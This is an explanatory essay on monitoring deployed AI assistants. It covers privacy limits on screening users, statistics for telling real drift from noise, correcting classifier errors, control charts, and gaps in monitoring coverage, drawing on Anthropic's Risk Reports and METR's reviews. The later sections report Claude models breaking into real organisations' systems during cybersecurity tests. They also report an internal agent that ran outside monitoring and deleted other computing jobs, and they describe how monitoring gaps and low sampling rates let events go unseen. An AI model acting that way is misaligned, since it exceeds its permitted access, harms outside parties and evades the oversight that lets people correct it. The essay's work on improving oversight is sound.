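A more basic objection is that looking for vulnerable users is intrusive. Somebody who tells a chatbot about hearing voices has not asked its developer for a psychiatric assessment. Any label the developer gives them is a guess about their health, and for rare conditions most of these guesses may be wrong. The label could leak, or a court could demand it. People who know that a company searches for signs of distress may also stop confiding in the chatbot, including some who have nobody else to tell.

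When people review conversations, the intrusion on users' privacy is more obvious. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a reviewer who felt as though she read people's diaries for a living. Her tiny team could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review.

The objection applies much more strongly to identifying individuals than to counting cases. To estimate a rate, a developer can take a random sample, remove names, and delete the labels after adding them up. This leaves almost nobody worse off, and without the count the developer wouldn't know whether its product was harming people. Identifying someone is justified only if it leads to help that the person would probably want, or if another person is in danger.

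OpenAI's practice partly follows this distinction. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that human reviewers examine conversations in which users plan to harm others, and may refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. At the time, it did not refer self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy.

Since May 2026, adult ChatGPT users have been able to name a contact whom OpenAI may alert if the user seems to be in danger of self-harm (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). When automated monitoring detects a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this person. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to do so within an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason but no transcript. The user's advance consent answers much of the objection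 to alerting someone else, but isolated people may have nobody to name.

Consent is more doubtful at the benefits agency, because the employer owns the assistant and caseworkers have to use it. The agency can justify searching for patterns that harm claimants, provided it tells staff and reports the results by group. It has no comparable reason to search for caseworkers who are depressed or lonely. If a caseworker mentions suicide to the assistant, the reply should give the numbers of a crisis line and a confidential counselling service, and no alert should go to a supervisor.

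## Telling a real change from noise between quarters

A rate can change between quarters even if the assistant and its users behave as before. The sample may differ by chance, the classifier may make more mistakes, or new caseworkers may account for a larger share of the conversations. Reviewers have to rule out these explanations before they tell the agency that behavior has changed. Rao and colleagues list detecting drift among the open challenges of monitoring, but most of the statistics a reviewer needs are old and fairly simple. All the example calculations below are invented.

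### What finding nothing means

The agency tolerates no answer that wrongly denies emergency housing. Suppose specialists read 3,000 randomly selected conversations and find no such answer. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n conversations is (1 − p)^n. With 3,000 conversations and a rate of 0.1 percent, that chance is about 5 percent, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.1 percent, or 120 conversations in the quarter.

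At 95 percent confidence, this upper limit is approximately 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of conversations read. Specialists would have to read about 30,000 conversations to bring the limit down to 12 a quarter.

The shortcut assumes that whoever reads the conversations recognises every case. If a classifier reads them and catches only 20 percent of cases, finding none in 3,000 is compatible with a rate of 0.5 percent, or 600 conversations. If nobody knows what share it catches, finding none sets no upper limit on the rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes this problem among AI agents that handle transactions. A language model used as a judge detected only about a fifth of the defect patterns, and it reported no defects in one dataset.

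### How large a change a sample can detect

Suppose caseworkers paste a claimant's medical notes into 0.15 percent of conversations, or 180 a quarter. A random sample of 3,000 conversations will contain 4.5 of these on average, but could easily contain two or eight. If reviewers find three in one quarter and seven in the next, they have learned almost nothing about whether the habit is spreading.

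Reviewers can calculate beforehand how many conversations they need. They first choose a significance level, usually 5 percent, which is the chance of reporting a change when there is none. They also choose the power, usually 80 percent, which is the chance of detecting a real change of a given size. With these choices, the number needed in each quarter is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

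Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates before and after the change.

| Change to detect | Number needed in each quarter |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers rise from 2.5% to 7% | 350 |
| Wrong answers rise from 2.5% to 5% | 900 |
| Wrong answers rise from 2.5% to 3.5% | 4,600 |
| Pasted notes rise from 0.15% to 0.30% | 16,000 |
| Pasted notes rise from 0.15% to 0.20% | 110,000 |

With the specialists' 400 answers, reviewers could detect the housing fault but would often miss a doubling of the error rate. To detect a rise in pasted notes from 0.15 to 0.20 percent, they would need almost all of the agency's conversations from both quarters. With 3,000 conversations, they could reliably detect only an increase of about fourfold or more.

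Even these numbers are too low if the same people account for many of the cases. A caseworker who pastes in notes once will probably do it again, so 60 conversations with one person contain less information than 60 with different people. If reviewers count all 60 conversations from each caseworker, and those conversations have a correlation of just 0.02, the number needed grows by a factor of 1 + 59 × 0.02, or about 2.2. The agency could not then detect the rise from 0.15 to 0.20 percent by comparing two quarters.

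Large platforms can make much more precise estimates. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to forbidden content. A language model labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each policy, which is typically enough to detect a weekly change of 5 to 6.5 percent in that share. The rise in pasted notes would be a change of 33 percent.

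Chance also affects whether the assistant meets its 3 percent limit. If its true error rate stays at 2.5 percent, a sample of 400 will contain more than 12 errors, and so exceed the limit, in about one quarter in five. If the true rate is 4 percent, the assistant will meet the limit in about one quarter in five. The agency can accept some false alarms because withdrawing a topic for a few days does less harm than leaving a fault in place. But reviewers should report the 95 percent confidence interval with the result. For 13 errors in 400, it is about 1.7 to 5.5 percent.

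With very large samples, trivial changes become statistically significant. If caseworkers open the linked passage in 40.0 percent of 60,000 answers one quarter and 40.6 percent the next, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the difference hardly matters. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance set beforehand, instead of whether it has changed at all. The paper is about medical AI that makes predictions, not chatbots, but the advice applies equally well to the benefits assistant.

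### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

The agency can use a classifier to look for pasted notes. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of all other conversations that it correctly leaves unflagged. Suppose the sensitivity is 80 percent. The table shows what happens if specificity slips from 99.9 to 99.8 percent while caseworkers behave exactly as before:

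| | Specificity 99.9% | Specificity 99.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 180 | 180 |
| Real cases flagged | 144 | 144 |
| Other conversations flagged | 120 | 240 |
| All flags, as a share of conversations | 0.22% | 0.32% |
| Share of flags that are right | 55% | 38% |

A reviewer who looked only at the flagged rate would report an increase of nearly half. Because almost every conversation could be flagged by mistake, Dobi and colleagues treat a sudden rise as suspect until someone has checked it. They rerun the labelling on the same items, and experts examine the flagged items that contribute most to the estimate.

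If reviewers know the classifier's error rates, they can correct the flagged rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a flagged rate of 0.22 percent, this gives (0.0022 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.15 percent. The formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, dates from a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains how to use it when a language model does the judging.

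The correction works only if the error rates are up to date. If reviewers apply the old specificity of 99.9 percent to the new flagged rate of 0.32 percent, they get a corrected rate of 0.27 percent and report that the problem has almost doubled. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that the correction becomes unstable when the formula's denominator is small, which happens with a weak classifier. If sensitivity were 20 percent, reviewers would divide by about 0.2, which multiplies any error in the flagged rate by about five.

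For rare patterns, specificity is also very hard to measure precisely enough. Suppose specialists check 3,000 conversations without pasted notes and find that the classifier flagged three of them. Their estimate of specificity is 99.9 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 99.7 to 99.98 percent. The corrected rate of pasted notes is 0.25 percent at the top of this range and below zero at the bottom.

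*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancy and fetal harm in police crash reports, applied the correction only to reports that had passed a first filter, about 78 percent of which were real cases. It did so because when only about one report in a thousand is a real case, false flags outnumber real cases unless specificity is almost perfect, and no correction can make the count reliable.

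Even more simply, the agency can have people read every flagged conversation. In the example, they would read 264 and confirm 144. If specificity slipped, they would read 384 and still confirm 144. Dividing 144 by the sensitivity of 80 percent gives 180 cases both times. The result still depends on the sensitivity, but a modest error there changes it much less. If the classifier really caught 70 percent of cases, the true count would be 206 instead of 180.

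A corrected rate also needs a margin of error that allows for uncertainty about the classifier's accuracy. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which studies AI and human reviews of scientific papers, calculated one by resampling. The researchers drew 82 papers at random from their 82, allowing repeats, drew slightly different values for sensitivity and specificity, and recalculated the corrected rate. They did this 10,000 times. Drawing whole papers preserved the similarity between judgements about the same paper. The agency could resample by caseworker in the same way.

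### Getting more from few human labels

People still need to search the unflagged conversations for cases, and a random search is slow because, in the example, there are only 36 cases among almost 120,000 conversations. Reviewers can find cases faster by checking more of the conversations that look suspicious and then giving each one less weight.

Suppose a loose filter marks 2,400 conversations as suspicious, and these contain 144 of the 180 cases. Specialists read 650 of the suspicious conversations and 2,350 of the other 117,600. They will find about 39 cases in the first group and perhaps one in the second, compared with 4 or 5 in a simple random sample of 3,000. In the estimate, each case found in the first group counts as 2,400 ÷ 650, or 3.7 cases, and each case found in the second counts as 50. The margin of error is about 0.08 percentage points, down from 0.14 with the simple random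 sample.

The estimate now depends heavily on how many cases the specialists happen to find in the second group. If they find none, they will estimate about 144 cases in all. One case raises the estimate to 194, and two raise it to 244, so reviewers should carefully check each case found there.

At Pinterest, sampling suspicious items more heavily made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues found that this method narrowed the confidence interval by about 46 percent. But when they weighted suspicious items too heavily, the interval became almost three times as wide as with moderate weighting.

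*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) tested a version that also divides the data into groups, such as age bands, and samples each group in proportion to its size. On a set of handwritten digits where the model was wrong 1 percent of the time, the method with 100 labels was about nine times as efficient as random sampling, meaning that random sampling would have needed roughly nine times as many labels for the same precision. On a set of credit records with an error rate of 19 percent, it was only 1.4 times as efficient. The method helps most when errors are rare and the model's own uncertainty is a good guide to where they are.

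Reviewers can also combine a few human labels with many from a language model. Suppose a model checks all 60,000 eligibility answers and marks 5 percent as wrong. In a random sample of 400 of these, it marks 4.5 percent as wrong, and specialists mark 3 percent. The model overstates the error rate by 1.5 points in this sample, so the corrected estimate for all answers is 5 − 1.5, or 3.5 percent. If the model usually agrees with the specialists, this estimate is more precise than one from the 400 answers alone. If it doesn't, the estimate is still unbiased, but the model's labels add little precision.

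Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use this approach for an alarm in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. Reviewers can check the alarm as often as they like, and the probability that it ever sounds falsely stays within a limit they choose. In one test, a small language model answered questions that became harder at step 200. At each step, the monitor received one correct answer and 15 labels from another model. The average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm sounded at about step 530 with correct answers alone and at about step 500 with the machine labels added. With the best labelling model, it sounded at step 450.

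This gain is useful but modest, and the researchers' usual settings allowed a 25 percent chance of a false alarm. The method also averages errors over the whole period since monitoring began, so a long good record delays the alarm. If an agency's assistant had worked well for two years and then got worse, the agency might wait a long time for an alarm.

Two other methods estimate how often a model itself fails, which can help before a new version goes live, but they can't measure what caseworkers do. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) estimated failure rates as low as a few in 100,000 from 1,024 labelled outputs. Direct sampling with the same number of labels mostly found no failures. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) repeatedly shift their sampling towards unfinished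 replies that look likely to end in a failure. They choose these replies using the model's internal signals, which a deployer that only buys access to a model usually can't see.

### When the mix of users changes

Suppose a software company uses an agent that can work with or without a person's approval of each step. New users let it run without approval in 20 percent of sessions and experienced users in 40 percent, much as Anthropic found among users of Claude Code. Over a quarter, the experienced users' share of sessions grows from 25 to 50 percent:

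| | Share of sessions before | Share of sessions after | Run without approval, both quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| New users | 75% | 50% | 20% |
| Experienced users | 25% | 50% | 40% |
| All users | 100% | 100% | 25% before, 30% after |

The total rises by 5 points although neither group has changed, so the rise doesn't show that users in general have become less careful. But the company now runs more sessions without approval than before, so if these are riskier, its overall risk has increased.

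To separate the two effects, reviewers can apply last quarter's shares to this quarter's rates. Suppose the rates had also risen, to 24 percent for new users and 44 percent for experienced ones. The total would then be 34 percent, but with the old shares it would be 0.75 × 24 + 0.25 × 44, or 29 percent. Of the 9-point rise, 4 points would come from changed behaviour and 5 from the changed mix of users.

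This works only if reviewers have thought of the right groups. They can also follow cohorts, which are groups of people who started in the same quarter:

| Started in | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 1 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Quarter 2 | | 20% | 40% |
| Quarter 3 | | | 20% |

Every cohort starts at 20 percent and moves to 40, so people are gaining experience in the same way as before. If the quarter 3 cohort had started at 30 percent, experience could not explain the higher starting rate. Reviewers would look for another cause, such as a new default setting or a different kind of recruit.

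People who leave can distort a cohort's figures. Suppose half the members of a cohort run 10 percent of their sessions without approval and the other half 30 percent, for an average of 20 percent. If the cautious half stop using the agent, the average rises to 30 percent although nobody has changed their behavior. Reviewers can avoid this by comparing only people who were active in both quarters, but they should also report how many left.

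A change in the mix of questions can also change the error rate. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a change in a model's inputs from a change in how those inputs relate to the right answer. If caseworkers ask more housing questions, which happen to be difficult, the assistant's error rate rises because its inputs have changed. When the housing rules changed, the same questions had different right answers. The agency may be able to accept a harder mix of questions, but it has to correct an outdated rulebook.

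A change in the mix of cases doesn't always affect performance. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* tracked a program that predicts blood culture results in an emergency department, over about 3,000 patient visits. The share of patients admitted to hospital fell below its normal range, but the program's performance stayed within its normal range.

### Charts for slow drift

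Control charts, which come from manufacturing, use a measurement's whole history, so they can reveal a slow decline that a comparison of two quarters would miss. Reviewers plot the measurement at regular intervals and draw limits around its normal value, usually three standard deviations on either side, then investigate any point outside the limits. Feng and colleagues call the ordinary variation within a stable system "common-cause variation" and an unexpected change in the system "special-cause variation".

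Suppose caseworkers normally open the linked passage in 40 percent of answers, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points from week to week. The limits are then 34 and 46 percent. If the normal value drops to 38 percent, most weeks will still fall well within the limits.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations in the same direction. Each week, reviewers looking for a decline calculate how many standard deviations the result is below normal, subtract 0.5, and add this to the previous total. If the total is negative, they reset it to zero. When it exceeds 5, they investigate.

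| Week | Passages opened | Standard deviations below normal | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 39% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 38% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 37% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 39% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 36% | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 38% | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 37% | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 37% | 1.5 | 5.5 |

No single week is outside the ordinary limits, but the CUSUM exceeds 5 in week 9. It was last at zero in week 2, so the decline probably began around week 3, and reviewers can look for something that changed then.

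*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives the average number of points before each kind of chart raises an alarm:

| Size of shift, in standard deviations | Ordinary control chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (a false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The ordinary chart detects large shifts slightly faster, so keeping both makes sense. On a quarterly chart, ten points take two and a half years, which is far too slow. The agency should plot its automatic measurements every week and look at the whole chart in the quarterly review. A hospital team described in *State of the AI* already checks use, failures and data drift weekly for its radiology programs.

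After a repair, reviewers can start the CUSUM at 2.5 instead of zero. If the repair has failed and the measurement is still one standard deviation off, the alarm then comes after about 6 points instead of 10. The higher starting value causes only slightly more false alarms.

A higher alarm limit means fewer false alarms but slower detection of real changes. *KAISEN* (2026) measured this on a monitor for clinical risk models, using 48 artificial shifts. Doubling the limit cut false alarms more than fivefold, but the monitor detected 38 shifts instead of 41, and the average delay before detection rose from about 1,800 patients to 3,400.

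These charts assume that measurements vary independently around a stable value, but many figures at a benefits agency will rise and fall with school terms or heating season. Feng and colleagues suggest predicting the expected value for each period and charting only the difference between the measured and expected values. The limits above are also unreliable for measures based on small counts, such as 31 checked answers a week, so the agency needs a chart designed for counts for them. The international standard *Control charts* (ISO, 2021) covers CUSUM methods for both measured and counted data.

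For the weekly answers, an alarm set at a fixed number of errors may be enough. At an error rate of 2.5 percent, three or more of the 31 answers will be wrong in about 4 percent of weeks, or twice a year, and four or more in 0.7 percent of weeks, or about once in three years. During the housing fault, when specialists would have found three or four errors in a typical week, an alarm set at four would have gone off after about two weeks on average.

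### False alarms when reviewers check many measures

If reviewers test 20 independent measures at the 5 percent level and nothing has changed, they have a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95 to the 20th power). If they break six measures down by ten topics, they run 60 tests and will get three false alarms on average. Even with only one measure, testing a new sample every week gives them a 49 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a 13-week quarter.

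A simple way to limit false alarms is to divide the significance level by the number of measures. With 20 measures, reviewers test each one at 0.25 percent instead of 5 percent. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5 percent, whether or not the measures are independent. But to keep the same chance of detecting a real change, reviewers need almost twice as many conversations.

When there are many measures, Dolin and colleagues recommend controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. In the usual procedure, reviewers calculate a p-value for each measure, which is the chance of a difference at least this large if nothing has changed. They rank the p-values from smallest to largest and compare each with a limit, which is its rank × the permitted share of false alarms ÷ the number of measures. They then flag every measure up to the last one whose p-value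 is within its limit.

Suppose the four smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.1. With a permitted share of 10 percent, the limits for the first four are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, so reviewers accept three changes as real. They would accept only one under the stricter method, which has a limit of 0.0025.

The agency shouldn't apply either method to its most serious criteria. One confirmed case of a family wrongly denied emergency housing requires action, however many other things the reviewers checked. For the other criteria, reviewers can choose a few main measures before the quarter starts and treat surprises in the remaining measures as leads to investigate. If one topic out of ten looks worse, specialists can check a new sample from that topic. A false alarm will seldom recur in the new sample, while a real fault usually will if the sample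 is large enough.

### Rescoring old data

When the agency changes a classifier or a definition, the old and new figures measure different things. Suppose it installs a new classifier, and the flagged rate for pasted notes rises from 0.22 to 0.32 percent. Reviewers should also run the new classifier on last quarter's conversations. If it flags 0.32 percent of those too, the change of classifier explains the whole rise. If it flags 0.26 percent, the remaining 0.06 percentage points need another explanation. The same check applies if the agency widens the definition to include notes that caseworkers have summarised in their own words.

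Rescoring requires the old conversations, which the agency may have deleted to protect claimants. In that case, it can run both classifiers on the same conversations for a month before retiring the old one, to measure how far their results differ.

A supplier may also update the model behind a classifier without telling the agency. Dobi and colleagues use fixed model versions where they can and test every update against expert-labelled items, because the share of violations that different models catch can vary by more than 10 percent. The agency could keep a fixed set of 10,000 invented or anonymised conversations that contain no pasted notes and run the classifier on them every quarter. If specificity fell from 99.9 to 99.8 percent, false flags would rise from about 10 to about 20. Because the conversations stay the same, a change in the sample could not explain the increase.

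A fixed set of labelled conversations eventually becomes outdated. If caseworkers start pasting photographs of medical notes instead of text, the classifier may miss them while still doing well on the old conversations, so specialists also need to label some new conversations each quarter. When reviewers publish a rescored figure, they should put the original beside it and state which classifier and definition produced each, so that nobody mistakes a correction for a change in what caseworkers do.

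## Whether the review itself can be believed

Even a careful sample describes only the conversations that reviewers can draw from. Coverage is the share of all use that a safeguard or measurement reaches. Suppose the benefits agency's appeals office still uses a link to the assistant that was left over from a trial and never connected to the logs. The specialists sample 400 answers from the logs, find 10 errors and pass the assistant with an error rate of 2.5 percent. Because the sample excludes the appeals office, they would get the same result even if every answer there were wrong.

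Let c be the share of use that the review covers and r the error rate in that share. The error rate for all use lies between c × r, if the rest contains no errors, and c × r + (1 − c), if everything in the rest is an error. With coverage of 90 percent and a measured rate of 2.5 percent, the range is 2.25 to 12.25 percent. A larger sample would make the estimate of r more precise but barely narrow the range. To be sure of meeting the 3 percent limit at that measured rate, the agency would need coverage of about 99.5 percent, even with no sampling error.

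The answers the review did not cover are unlikely to all be wrong, but it is risky to assume they resemble the others, because trials, contractors and special settings are common reasons for traffic to bypass the usual logs.

### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic disclosed a much larger gap in the second edition of its *Risk Report* (August 2026). The company uses classifiers to stop its stronger models from helping anyone make biological weapons. But its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their replies, lacked these classifiers from May 2025, when Anthropic released the first models protected by them, until April 2026.

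About 50,000 people had this access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web. Outside vendors had vetted them, and many vendors had no screening that could have stopped someone who wanted such weapons. The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the recording of flagged conversations. Staff therefore had no flags from these platforms to review, just as if nobody had asked anything dangerous. For eleven months, they would have met a criterion such as "staff review every flagged conversation within a day."

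The first edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in February, while the gap was still open. It rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". The safeguards it listed included real-time classifiers and manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers, but 50,000 people were exempt and Anthropic had not vetted them. Anthropic now acknowledges that in February it had not considered the feedback platforms as a possible source of risk.

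Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it later used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people sent in the period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful replies. Staff read all the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clear misuse, though a handful of conversations covered knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses.

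This is good evidence against widespread misuse, but weaker evidence against a single careful attacker. Its strength depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 would have missed. Anthropic also concedes that an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job at a vendor before April 2026, so a real attempt might be among the 378 transcripts that it mostly set aside. Finding nothing in 30 of them is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with as many as 34 harmful ones among the 378. But most conversations were short, and Anthropic believes that serious help with a weapon would take repeated contact over weeks.

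Anthropic then corrected February's rating from "very low" to "low". It had found no harm, but it had less reason to trust its safeguards, and it wrote that other gaps it did not know about were now more likely. (The August report also raised the rating for misalignment, the risk that models themselves act against people's intentions, from "very low" to "low". That was a separate decision, prompted by incidents in cybersecurity tests.)

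In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case. Staff noticed these transcripts in August while assembling files for METR. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access and found no further case as serious.

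### Finding the routes that nobody listed

In both cases, people had examined the traffic they knew about. The benefits agency can reduce the risk of missing other traffic by listing every route to the model, comparing logged traffic with total traffic, and sending test inputs through each route.

The routes to the agency's model might include the assistant's own page, a button in the case-management software, the appeals office's link, the programmers' test copy and an overnight program that sends questions in batches. The agency should compile the list from access keys and invoices as well as from memory. For each route, it should record which safeguards run, who is exempt and until when, and who reads the logs. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the cybersecurity tests, and who, "if anyone", was responsible for reviewing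 them. An agency should be able to answer the same questions about all its routes.

The agency can then compare its logs with the developer's usage records. Suppose the logs contain 120,000 conversations and the developer counts 132,000. The logs then cover 91 percent of conversations, and someone has to explain the other 12,000. Perhaps 9,000 came from the appeals office and 3,000 from automated tests. This comparison can expose a route missing from the list, because the developer charges for that traffic too. Comparing the two may take some work, since developers often count requests or words instead of conversations.

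Logging a conversation doesn't prove that a safeguard checked it. Anthropic had the transcripts from its feedback platforms, but the classifiers had processed none of the 133 million exchanges there. The agency should therefore also compare total traffic with the number of conversations that each safeguard processed.

For the test inputs, the agency can invent a harmless phrase and set the filter to block it. Each week, someone sends the phrase through every route from an ordinary account, then checks whether the filter blocked it, the log recorded it and the alert reached a person. A test like this on the feedback platforms would probably have exposed Anthropic's fault in its first week. The test shows only that the filter is connected, so the agency also needs to test whether the filter recognises real problems. A setting that switches off a safeguard should not be able to switch off its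 log too.

Some gaps are deliberate, because monitoring everything costs too much. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), by a security blogger, lists Anthropic's sampling rates for monitoring its own staff's use of Claude, which range from 100 percent for some traffic to 0.2 percent or less for the rest. If a fault appears in 100 exchanges and monitors sample 0.2 percent of them, they have an 18 percent chance of catching it even once. That rate is enough to measure common behaviour but too low to catch rare events reliably.

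Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an agent at the company that ran outside the monitoring and deleted a large number of other computing jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company says it has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

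A review should state the coverage next to each result, for example "2.5 percent of answers wrong, measured on 91 percent of conversations". The agency can also make coverage a criterion, set a minimum of perhaps 98 percent, and assign an owner who must close any unexplained gap within a month.

### METR's review of the February report

In spring 2026, METR reviewed the February report's section on automated research, but not the two on chemical and biological weapons. Its review did not cover the part that Anthropic later corrected. An outside review may cover only part of a report, and readers who hear that "METR reviewed the report" may assume it covered everything.

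According to the section, Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

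METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists several problems with this evidence. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so even a unanimous result could not show that the risk was very low. The survey's title and wording may have suggested which answer Anthropic expected. Anthropic contacted only the five people who at first gave less reassuring answers to clarify what they meant. METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it, for instance if it ran all the experiments while people chose the direction.

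METR concluded that the evidence was inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. A reviewer can reach the right rating for poor reasons, and the same reasoning may lead to a wrong rating in the next review.

METR wrote two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood on 27 April and one that took account of corrections it expected Anthropic to make. The second version dropped two objections. One was that Anthropic had written that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. The other was that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the software improvements. METR kept its other objections and its verdict, since the corrected wording did not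 make the survey stronger evidence.

### Self-review or outside review

People who run a system know things an outsider would not think to ask about. METR could hardly have found the missing classifiers by reading the February report, because it did not mention the feedback platforms. Anthropic found the gap and published it, along with several other embarrassing failures. Zvi, at first sceptical of these reports, now credits the company with revealing alarming information it did not have to disclose. Zvi also reports that a METR staff member tested Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, but none as severe as those the company already knew about.

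When an organization reviews its own AI system, readers learn only about the failures that insiders found and chose to publish, and can't tell whether these are most of the failures or only a few. Insiders also have a stake in the result, since a bad rating could delay a product or embarrass the manager who bought it.

Outsiders can help even before they read anything. Anthropic's staff found the fourth break-in because they had to prepare files for METR. In April 2026, an outside tip also led the company to contractors who were using models beyond their assigned work. Anthropic ended their access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it had been open for several weeks.

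Outside reviews differ greatly in how much the reviewers see and how freely they can write. METR's work on Anthropic in 2026 shows the range. After its May review, METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before release (METR, 2026). Two reviews of the August report followed: Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The second was part of a larger project, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

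| METR's work | Evidence from Anthropic | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| February report, automated research (May) | Non-public documents and answers to questions | Could redact or veto, but did neither |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | Test scores, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days' access to the model | Could review and edit the summary |
| August report, misalignment (October) | The internal version of the report only | Could redact or veto, but did neither |
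| AI's effect on the pace of research (November) | Extensive non-public data | Redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

METR had extensive access for the November assessment, but the public saw little of the best evidence. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason, as is the need to keep a monitoring system's known weaknesses secret, but readers then have to rely on METR's account of what the evidence showed. An outside reviewer should insist on at least the freedom METR had to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say what kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

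In November, METR, an outside reviewer, agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by 15 July. That threshold is reached when automation doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic judged that its research had become significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

However, METR published this view 113 days after 15 July. AI time horizons roughly double in that time, at the rate METR has measured. An outside review this slow can correct a company's reasoning, but it comes too late to help decide whether to switch something off next week.

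Outside review also costs money, and whoever pays may gain influence. METR evaluated Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, which removes that source of pressure. But METR still depended on Anthropic for access, and a company could give less access to a reviewer it disliked. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers (Anthropic). This power is useful because it takes part of the choice away from the people under review, but the Trust did not request a review of the August report.

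The benefits agency can't hire METR every quarter, but it could exchange specialists with a similar agency. The visitors would regrade 50 of the 400 answers without seeing the first grades, which takes about 12 hours at 15 minutes an answer. If they found several errors that the agency's own specialists had passed, the agency would recheck the whole sample. The visitors should also choose one other part of the review to examine, and ask for the list of routes. An exchange once a year is probably enough, with the agency reviewing itself in the other quarters. A developer whose mistakes could be catastrophic needs outside scrutiny more often and in more depth.

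### What to write in the review record

A trustworthy record lets someone who was not there see what the reviewers knew and where they might be wrong. For the benefits agency, part of it might look like this:

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence cut-off | 30 June. One later finding, from 9 July, is included and marked. |
| Gaps | Logs cover 91 percent of conversations. Nobody checked the appeals office's answers. |
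| Dissent | One specialist wanted to withdraw disability answers too, because four of the nine remaining errors concerned them. |
| Correction | The previous review gave coverage as 100 percent. It was 93 percent, because the appeals office's link was already in use. |
| Changed criteria | None. |
| Authority | The head of benefits policy can withdraw a topic. The deputy director can switch off the assistant. |

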